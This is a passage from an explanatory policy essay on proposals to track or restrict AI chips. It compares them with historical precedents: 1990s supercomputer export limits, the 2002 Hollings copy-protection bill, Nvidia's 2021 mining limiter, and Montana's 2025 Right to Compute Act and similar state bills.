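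The Act would, however, apply to an American who sells a used H100 to a buyer in another country, because that sale is an export. A private owner outside the United States could face more requirements. If a German data centre sold an old H100 to a hobbyist in Berlin, Huizenga's text would oblige Commerce to require a security mechanism for the chip, because it is a data-centre product changing hands in a foreign country. The hobbyist could not use the certification method, which needs an American company, or one that Commerce considers reliable, to stay in control of the chip. That leaves home inspections or a ping, unless Commerce finds a less burdensome method. Commerce could also record the hobbyist as the chip's current user. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the measures, went further in the hearing and said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which, taken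 literally, would include the chips in phones that tourists take abroad.

Location checks that use a ping work through software or firmware, so Nvidia could add them to chips people already own with an update. Extending the checks to chips inside the United States would require a new law but no new hardware.

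## Earlier limits on ordinary computers and graphics cards

The United States began restricting foreign sales of supercomputers during the Cold War, decades before its export rules on AI chips, because engineers use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles. In the 1990s desktop computers became as fast as some of the machines on the control list, so officials had to either raise the limit or control desktops. Critics of GPU tracking expect governments to face the same choice.

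### How desktop computers became legal supercomputers

The rules measured a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a unit the government invented for the purpose. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report written for Congress, traces the increases that followed. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, ranging from almost no restriction for Western Europe and Japan to an almost complete ban for Iran and North Korea. The table's figures from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in a middle group of about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

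| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1992 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

Military buyers in the middle group faced a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS in 1996. The next year, American companies shipped fast computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to military users in China. Congress responded with a law that took effect in February 1998. Anyone exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the middle group, even to a civilian, had to notify the Commerce Department and wait ten days. If any of several departments objected during that time, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to check later that each computer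 was where the exporter had said it would be. The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

Computer makers exceeded that figure in less than two years. At an October 1999 hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), Dan Hoydysh, speaking for an industry coalition, said that processors had gone from about 500 to 1,700 MTOPS in twelve months. Apple (1999) had launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August as the first personal computer with "supercomputer-level performance". Hoydysh put it at about 2,700 MTOPS.

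Apple could legally sell a G4 to a civilian in Moscow, for example, after the ten-day wait. But the exporter had to name the final user of each machine, and companies that sell through chains of distributors usually don't know who that will be. This requirement kept Apple from marketing the G4 in more than fifty countries until January, according to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000). The technology investor Esther Dyson (1999) passed on a plea for help from an Apple dealer in Russia, whom she described as honest and afraid of dishonest competitors.

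Apple used the episode in its advertising, as Tom's Hardware recounts in *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. The Commerce Department controlled computers as civilian goods with possible military uses, though some later retellings, such as Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*, put the G4 in the same legal category as weapons.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, told the committee that the law would treat ordinary PCs and laptops as high-performance computers once they passed 2,000 MTOPS. Inspectors would have to visit every one sold to the middle group. If a bank bought another computer, they would have to go back. One American company had decided not to sell its fastest PCs and laptops in these countries. Hoydysh said other companies had removed features to get under the limit.

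The inspections were already failing. By November 1998 Commerce had checked 104 of the 390 computers exported in the previous financial year, and China had blocked checks on many of the rest. In January 2002 the backlog was about 700 computers, some no longer fast enough to need controls. A register of gaming cards would have the same problem on a far larger scale, because owners sell, break and throw away cards faster than officials could check them.

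### Why the government kept raising the limit

The Clinton administration had foreseen the problem. On 1 July 1999, two months before Apple launched the G4, it announced that it would raise the 2,000 figure to 6,500 and increase the licence limits too. The White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999) records Daley showing reporters a PlayStation that would have needed controls by Christmas under the old rules. The old limit still applied to the G4 because the 6,500 figure could not take effect until Congress's six months ended in late January.

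Officials gave several reasons for the increase. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) called machines up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable" because companies sold so many of them. Clinton's *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (1999) predicted sales of five million such business computers the next year and noted that European and Asian companies could also make them. Reinsch's department had counted 170 manufacturers, more than 120 of them outside the United States. Podesta estimated that keeping the old limits would cost American companies nearly $4 billion in sales over four years. The Pentagon also wanted a prosperous computer industry because it bought the industry's products.

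The officials had also decided that software, test data and manufacturing skill mattered more than computing power to a country trying to build a bomb. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that engineers had designed the stealth fighter on a machine of about 100 MTOPS, and that smaller machines "just work longer". According to Reinsch, the computers used to design the weapons in the American arsenal ran at less than 1,000 MTOPS.

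Gary Milhollin, who ran a project against the spread of nuclear weapons, told the same committee that the notice system was cheap and worked. Companies filled in a form and waited ten days, and the system had stopped sales to an Indian operator of plutonium-producing reactors and a Chinese institute that made missile parts. He expected at least a hundred American computers to reach weapons sites if the limit rose. Figures from Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) gave him some support. Of 938 exports companies proposed in about a year, officials had required licence applications for 101 and approved only 16 of those.

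Later increases had weaker justifications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, which the Bush administration justified by saying ten companies would be selling servers of that speed in early 2002. The auditors contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. The administration had relied on industry claims and had barely studied the military consequences. By then the limit was far above the speed of ordinary products, since most new desktops in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

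Linking computers together weakened the limits further. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had joined readily available machines into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence limit was 28,000. Officials did not respond by restricting the small machines. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end these controls, but the 1998 law still required them. In 2002 the State Department argued that clustering had made the controls unenforceable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) removed the licence requirement up to 190,000 MTOPS for every country not under embargo or sanctions. In 2006 the bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with a new measure.

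### What the supercomputer limits suggest about GPUs

This history mostly supports the people who want to track AI chips. The critics are right that a fixed limit eventually covers home computers, but this one covered them for about five months, and only for exports. No American needed permission to own a G4. Congress had deliberately made the limit slow to relax, but the President still raised it five times between 1999 and 2002.

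The reasons for those increases apply less well to AI. Officials stopped restricting desktop computers because they had concluded that weapons development was not held back by a lack of computing power, but AI risk advocates want to control chips because they think computing power is the bottleneck in building dangerous AI. If ordinary computers became able to train such AI, a government that shared this view would have no such reason to stop restricting them.

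Commercial pressure also differs. Foreign companies could have replaced American PC makers in 1999, but today Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The companies that lobbied in 1999 also depended on the products the limit covered. Nvidia earned less than a tenth of its revenue from gaming in its 2025 financial year, so it has less to lose from rules on gaming cards.

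Since October 2023, American export limits for China have covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, as *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) notes. Three years later, unlike in the earlier cases, the United States had not raised the limit to exempt the card or its successor, the RTX 5090. *Whack-a-Chip* describes a cycle in which Chinese companies buy chips that fall just below the limit and officials are tempted to widen the controls. This is closer to what the critics fear, but it is export policy aimed at one rival country and has put no duty on owners in the United States.

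*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes security devices for AI chips, argues that training across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, so governments can concentrate on data centres. If that is right, they will never face the choice officials faced in 1999. The Pluralis run has since shown that people can train a small model mostly on gaming cards, but that model was far below frontier scale.

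Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official, suggested a different kind of limit at the 1999 hearing. He saw no point in controlling desktops but wanted tougher controls on supercomputers and the software that runs on them. He would have exempted any machine with fewer than eight processors, because the dangerous work needed many processors with fast connections to memory. Like the Chip Security Act's test of whether a chip is meant for data centres, this limit depends on design. Faster chips alone would not bring home computers under it, but it would have missed the clusters.

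### The 2002 copy-protection bill

Congress came closer to regulating everyone's computers during a dispute over films and music. By 2002 people were copying huge numbers of songs over the internet, and Disney and other media companies wanted computer makers to prevent it. Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* on 21 March 2002.

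The bill gave device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups twelve months to agree on a standard security system. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, would choose one. Companies would be barred from shipping digital media devices without the system, and no one would be allowed to remove it. The definition covered any hardware or software that could copy, play or retrieve copyrighted works in digital form, including every personal computer. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten published a running list of everyday products that he thought the definition would cover, including toys.

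Free software was especially at risk because anyone can edit the program and remove the copy protection. USENIX's *S. 2048*, a 2002 lecture slide, warned that open-source media players and general-purpose computers would probably be illegal. Officials would have had the same problem with open-weight models under CAIP's 2024 bill, which calls for developers to stop others from altering a model.

Intel and other computer companies opposed the bill, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had already written to Hollings against an earlier draft, in a letter listed in Curlie's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*. The bill never came to a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended. The index of the Congressional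 Record, in govinfo's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*, has no entry for it after the day Hollings introduced it. In January 2003 the main record companies' association agreed with two computer industry groups to oppose such mandates.

In 2003 the FCC adopted a narrower rule, which required equipment that receives digital television, including receivers built into PCs, to obey a marker that broadcasters could add to prevent copying. The rule's text is on Govinfo. A federal appeals court struck it down in May 2005, before it took effect, because Congress had not given the FCC power over what devices do with a broadcast after receiving it.

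Critics of chip tracking can say that a complaint about copied films produced a bill covering every computer in the country, and that officials tried again within two years. Supporters can answer that the broad bill and the narrow rule both failed, and that computer companies had the money and the motive to fight them. A milder form of copy protection did spread without a mandate. Most graphics cards now encrypt the signal when they send a protected film to a screen, but owners can still run whatever they like on the rest of the computer.

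Hollings had to cover every device because any computer can copy a song, whereas very few can train an advanced AI model. A typical laptop would need about 800 years at full speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which MIRI's treaty bans training. But a finished model, like a song, is a file that anyone can copy, and one that runs on a laptop takes up about as much space as a film on a DVD. A government trying to stop people from running such a file would face the same problem as Hollings.

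### Doctorow's war on general-purpose computing

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who also worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, drew a general lesson from these fights in a December 2011 talk in Berlin, *The Coming War on General Computation*, and in an essay soon afterwards.

Doctorow says lawmakers are used to regulating machines that do particular jobs. They can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without one is still a car. They know not to ban wheels just because bank robbers use them, since other vehicles need wheels too. Lawmakers see the computer as being like the car, with features they can remove, but he argues it is more like the wheel. A computer can run any program that anyone can write, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those regulators fear.

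Engineers can only restrict an ordinary computer by adding a program that watches what the owner does and refuses certain requests. This program is useless if the owner can remove it, so its makers have to hide it or lock the owner out. Doctorow's example is the record company Sony BMG, which in 2005 sold millions of music CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on customers' computers. The software hid itself from the owner, and virus writers used the same hiding place. Doctorow concludes that any rule against one kind of program turns into surveillance and control of the whole machine.

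He expected the demands over copyright to be followed by others from people worried about 3D-printed guns, altered radios and biology equipment, and he admitted that some programs would frighten even him. Concerns about AI fit this prediction well. He argued that owners should be able to know and decide what their computers are doing, because people will depend on computers for everything from their cars to their hearing aids.

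This is a strong argument against trying to control which AI models people run at home. Shavit rejected chip-based rules on home use for much the same reason.

Doctorow's point that a computer can run any program works less well against limits on quantity, because it ignores how long the program takes, which is what matters for training. An inspector can count the chips in a warehouse, and a manufacturer can put less memory on a card, without knowing what people run. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents doesn't require a hidden program on anybody's laptop. A limit on chips in data centres would lead to the outcome Doctorow warns of only if it stopped working and governments decided to police home computers instead.

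### Nvidia's mining limiter

AI 2040 suggests consumer chips that cannot train AI as a possible future measure. The closest precedent is a limit that Nvidia put on its own gaming cards in 2021. Gamers could hardly find a card at the time, partly because other people were buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Mining means doing huge numbers of calculations for a chance to earn new coins.

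In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, without slowing games. In May it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, labelled LHR, for "Lite Hash Rate". It also sold separate processors for miners. These had no display outputs, so miners could not later resell them to gamers, and some reviewers suspected that Nvidia was also protecting its future sales.

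No government had asked for Nvidia's limiter, and buyers did not have to register or ask permission, but their cards were worse at one task. Nvidia's rival AMD said it would not block any kind of work on its cards, so anyone who objected to the limiter could buy an AMD card instead. The home-server owner who worried about Plan A bought one.

Nvidia had presented the limiter as secure, but within weeks it mistakenly lifted the limit in a test version of its own software. In early 2022, hackers who had stolen the company's files demanded that it remove the limiter. By May 2022, miners could get software that restored full speed.

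Nvidia dropped the limiter after about twenty months because Ethereum switched on 15 September 2022 to a system that needs no mining. Nvidia launched its next generation of gaming cards the following month without a limiter, and a software update removed the limiter from older cards.

This precedent supports people who doubt that manufacturers can make a chip unable to train AI. Ethereum mining was a single, well-known calculation that hardly anyone did for another purpose, so it was unusually easy to recognise. Developers train AI in many ways and keep inventing new ones. Nvidia could not keep even its mining limiter working for much more than a year, so a software limiter on AI training is unlikely to hold against a government building a secret stockpile.

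Nvidia's limit also had a lower standard to meet in 2021. It only needed to make the cards less attractive to miners, so it could still help if some people got around it. A limit on AI training would need to be more reliable, because if someone wrote software that defeated it, others could copy that software and unlock every card of the same model. Physical changes, such as reducing a card's memory, would be much harder to undo, but less memory would also make the card worse for hobbyists who run AI models.

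Advocates can still point out that the limiter applied to cards sold by the million without a register of owners, that most gamers never noticed it, and that Nvidia withdrew it when it no longer served a purpose. Withdrawing it was easy because Nvidia could decide alone. If a law required the limit, officials would have to agree that the danger had passed, and AI training, unlike Ethereum mining, may never stop mattering. A redesign would also leave existing cards at full speed, as Nvidia did in 2021, and their owners would have good reason to keep them.

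## Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to pass a law limiting government restrictions on people's computers. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, requires any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Its preamble objects to the "far-reaching restrictions" that federal and state governments increasingly propose on owning and using computers.

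### What the act covers

Computational resources are any tools, systems or infrastructure that help with computing, or with storing, sending or using information. The definition includes hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography and has no size limit, so it covers a phone, a gaming card, an open-weight model and a data centre with 100,000 H100s.

A government interest is compelling if it is "of the highest order in protecting the public" and officials cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. The act's examples are making the operators of AI-run infrastructure plan for risks, dealing with fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances that data centres cause, but other interests can also qualify. American courts call a test like this strict scrutiny and apply it, for example, to laws that ban speech because of its content. Most of those laws fail the test.

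The act also places one duty on private parties. If an AI system helps to control critical infrastructure and plays a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, whoever uses it must write a risk management policy. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the operator can write it after switching the system on. The act does not define a consequential decision, set a penalty for having no policy or require anyone to inspect one. An earlier version would have required a way to shut such systems down, and *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) still lists the act under that description. Someone running a model on a home computer would not have to write a policy.

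The Montana Senate passed the bill 50–0 and the House passed it 61–38. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, and it took effect at once.

### From cryptocurrency mining to a model bill

The movement grew out of campaigns for the right to use encryption and to mine cryptocurrency, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. Daniel Zolnikov, the Republican state senator who sponsored Montana's act, had steered one of the first "right to mine" laws through the legislature in 2023. The Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, produced the new bill partly in response to more than 600 AI bills that had appeared in state legislatures the year before. Tanner Avery, who worked on the bill at the institute, feared that rules on developers would crush start-ups and open-source models.

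In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon got the idea from Steve Cobb, a former resident who worked for an AI start-up and had written his own model policy. Ammon proposed an amendment to the state constitution, largely in response to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although a state constitution cannot block a federal order. He thought the order would favour the biggest companies. "We don't want three giant companies controlling the whole space," he said.

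The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative association that writes model bills for state legislators, then produced the *Right to Compute Act*. It repeats Montana's text almost word for word, with blanks for the state's name and the relevant articles of its constitution, but leaves out the duty to write a risk policy.

The table lists the bills and what happened to them.

| Bill | How it differs from Montana's act | Outcome |
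|---|---|---|
| Montana, SB 212 | | Signed 16 April 2025 |
| New Hampshire, CACR 6 | Would have amended the state constitution | House killed it on 7 January 2026 |
| New Hampshire, HB 1124 | Also cites the state's right to privacy | House passed it on 11 March 2026; Senate sent it for further study on 14 May |
| Ohio, HB 392 | Does not bind the state legislature | Introduced 7 July 2025; committee approved it on 10 June 2026; no House vote by August |
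| South Carolina, H. 4657 | Same test | Introduced 13 January 2026; no further step by June |
| Idaho | | Stopped in committee by early 2026 |

Montana therefore seems to have remained the only state with such a law in late 2026. In New Hampshire, a House committee rejected the constitutional amendment 17–0 (New Hampshire General Court, *relating to the right to compute*, 2025). Another committee backed the ordinary bill 15–0, but a Senate committee then voted 5–0 to set it aside (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). The Ohio dates come from FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. The South Carolina dates come from the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading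 Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported the failure in Idaho and said that South Dakota was considering a bill.

### If Montana made gamers register their cards

Suppose Montana's justice department ordered residents to register any RTX 5090 they own and fined people for using unregistered cards. A resident challenging the order could easily show that the card is a computational resource, that the department is a government body under the act, and that playing games is lawful.

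It is less clear whether the act covers a register. The act applies to a rule, condition or permit that "restricts the common or intended use" of a computer. A licence to own a card would certainly be covered. A fine for using an unregistered card probably would be too, because the owner could not legally use the card until registering it. A record of sales, the measure Yudkowsky asked for in 2023, might not be covered, because the state could argue that buyers were still free to use their cards.

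The main sentence is also ambiguous where it describes restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every restriction on computers infringes those rights, or that the act applies only to the restrictions that do. On the narrower reading, the owner would also have to prove the infringement, and a judge might think a one-page form too small a burden to infringe those rights.

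If the owner got past these points, the state would have to justify its order. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that a register of gaming cards is necessary. That would be hard, because a single card would need thousands of years for a frontier training run. A register of large clusters would be less restrictive and would find far more of the computing power that matters, so the order would probably fail.

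A register limited to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold in MIRI's treaty, would stand a better chance. But the state would still have to explain what it gained by listing Montana's clusters when a company could put its chips in Wyoming. Almost any state register has this problem, which is one reason most proposals for tracking chips are national or international.

The two sides disagree most over who has to prove what. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, praises the test for limiting officials to "tangible, evidence-based threats". MIRI set its limits low because nobody knows how large a cluster has to be before it becomes dangerous, and under Montana's test that uncertainty would count against the limits. Yudkowsky would reply that with superintelligence, the proof may arrive too late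 for anyone to act on it.

The test does not protect gaming cards permanently, either. If better algorithms let people train dangerous AI on a few home computers, the state would have the evidence it needs, and the same register might pass the test.

### If Congress or a treaty did the same

If Congress passed CAIP's 2024 bill, which would require a form for every transfer of a high-performance chip, and the new agency counted the RTX 5090 as one, Montana's act would not help the owner in Billings. Its definition of a government entity covers only state and local bodies. Its section "Preemption by federal law" provides that nothing in the act may override federal laws, but this changes little, because the US Constitution already puts federal law above state law. Although the preamble objects to federal proposals, the act contains no rule against them.

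The Constitution ranks treaties above state law too. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law implementing a migratory bird treaty, although Missouri claimed the right to regulate the birds itself. If the United States joined MIRI's treaty and Congress passed a law to enforce it, Montana could not keep American and Chinese inspectors away from a cluster in the state.

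A state could still refuse to help enforce a federal GPU law. Sheriffs from Montana and Arizona won *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot make local officers run background checks on gun buyers. Under the same rule, Congress could not make Montana's police collect GPU forms.

Ohio's bill might turn such a refusal into a duty. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would forbid state agencies and local governments to "enforce" any law that restricts the lawful use or possession of a computer, unless the law passes the test. The bill has no section on federal law. Read literally, it would keep Ohio's police from enforcing a federal register that was broader than necessary. This would matter if federal agents needed local officers to visit homes, but it would matter very little if manufacturers and shops filled in the register online.

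Owners would keep the protection of the federal Constitution with or without a right-to-compute law, and could still make the argument about prior restraint that Will Duffield made against CAIP's bill.

### Whether a statute can secure the right

Even against the state, the act is weaker than its name suggests. Ammon has compared the right to compute to freedom of the press and the right to bear arms. Those rights bind legislators because they are in a constitution, but Montana's act is an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can repeal or override. A legislature that wanted a register of gaming cards could exempt the register from the act, or declare in the law creating it that the measure was necessary and narrowly tailored.

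The act tries to get around this by linking itself to the constitution. Its findings describe the right to own and use computers as part of the rights to property and free expression that Montana's constitution already guarantees. But courts decide what the constitution means, and legislators cannot change that by passing a statute. A sympathetic judge might give the findings some weight. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) shows the act filed in the state code under "State agency actions affecting private property", which fairly describes what the act can limit.

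Critics also say that the phrase "lawful purposes" may make the right meaningless, since the legislature decides what is lawful. If it made running an unlicensed AI model a crime, anyone who ran one would no longer have a lawful purpose. Judges usually avoid readings that make a law pointless, so a city probably could not get around the act by banning an activity and then calling it unlawful, but the legislature could because it can amend the act.

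Rights such as free speech are most useful to unpopular people. Critics doubt that the Montana act would protect a use of computers that the public feared, because its examples of compelling interests are mostly things voters want regulated, such as fraud and deepfakes. The public could easily come to fear powerful open-weight models run at home.

Barkley and Chinault work at the Abundance Institute, as does Neil Chilson, who criticised CAIP's bill. Arguing for a right to compute in a piece for the State Policy Network, they describe a family that needs special approval because its home server or local AI system is too powerful. They say that California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill of 2024, moved in that direction, and that a right to compute would give people in Colorado a defence against that state's AI law. But both measures came from state legislatures, which could have overridden an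 earlier right-to-compute statute. Barkley and Chinault acknowledge that SB 1047's thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but they object to the precedent, which they think would make it easier to regulate smaller amounts of computing later.

Ohio's bill excludes the General Assembly from its definition of a state agency, so it would mainly let the state restrain its own agencies and cities. One of its sponsors, Steve Demetriou, has also backed a bill that would require local governments to give public notice and take comments before rezoning industrial land to restrict cryptocurrency mining.

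The amendment that New Hampshire rejected would have addressed most of these objections. It said that "the right of individuals to use computation resources shall not be infringed", which would have bound the legislature as well. It named individuals, not companies, and listed no exceptions. The lack of exceptions may have worried the committee, since the right might also have protected people who use computers for fraud. Federal law would still have overridden the amendment.

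Supporters answer that the principle is worth stating even in a statute. Barkley and Chinault argue that it gives courts, agencies and future lawmakers a baseline. A legislature that wanted to license home computers would have to set the right aside in public, and an agency could not license them without new authority. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, told Pluribus News that the right reverses the burden of proof, so that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty". He also hopes, in the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, that such laws will counter what he calls fear-based narratives. This is a good argument when applied to rules made by agencies and cities, but a later legislature could still set the right aside, although doing so would be more awkward.

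Some opponents think the laws would do too much. In the same article, which ohjeez (2026) quoted on Hacker News, an interviewee named Wilcox said of the test: "Most oversight can't clear that bar. That's the point." Wilcox expected legal challenges to safety testing before release, bias audits and transparency rules. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI regulation, called the idea "deeply out of touch" because polls show most people want rules for AI. The challenges Wilcox predicts could succeed against an agency's rules, but a safety law passed by the legislature would be much harder to stop.

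Neither side cites a court case applying Montana's act. Until there is one, nobody can know how strictly judges will read "demonstrably necessary", or whether they will accept that a register restricts computer use.

### Home users and data centres

The Abundance Institute's examples are about families and independent researchers, but the act's protection has no upper size limit. A company with 100,000 AI chips can use it against a city as easily as a gamer can, and has more money for lawyers. According to a comment in the Hacker News discussion *Montana passes Right to Compute act*, the Frontier Institute predicted that the bill would make Montana a "world-class destination" for AI and data centre investment. Critics there replied that nobody was stopping people from running a server at home.

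The Reason Foundation, which publishes Reason magazine, supported the Ohio bill in its testimony, *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025), but wanted narrower exceptions. It feared that hostile towns would use the public-nuisance exception to raise energy charges on data centres already in operation. It also objected that the exception for harmful AI content did not specify who must have created the content, so a state agency might punish an AI company for what a user did. Both exceptions were still in the text that the committee approved in June 2026.

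Ohio's test is also looser than Montana's. In Montana a restriction fails if a less restrictive one would work, while officials in Ohio would have to show only that they could not achieve their aim without burdening lawful computing at all. This would make a register of gaming cards somewhat easier to defend in Ohio. In 2025 testimony on the Mackinac Center's website, a supporter of the bill asked the committee to bring the bill's definition closer to Montana's.

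Data centres have the most to gain from right-to-compute laws now because local governments already restrict them over noise, water and electricity. Hardly any state or city has tried to limit the computers people own at home. Supporters can argue that a right is easiest to establish before anyone wants to violate it, and that the nuisance exception leaves neighbours some protection.

Montana's act limits only governments, which leaves another gap for people mainly worried about restrictions on personal computers. Some critics say that a real right to compute would also forbid manufacturers to lock the devices they sell. Many phones run only the apps that their maker approves, and the act does not change this. It also would not have affected Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which no government had asked for. The act leaves copyright law as it is, including the federal ban on breaking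 many digital locks. If the United States adopted the suggestion in *AI 2040* and had manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, buyers in Montana would get the same chips as everyone else.
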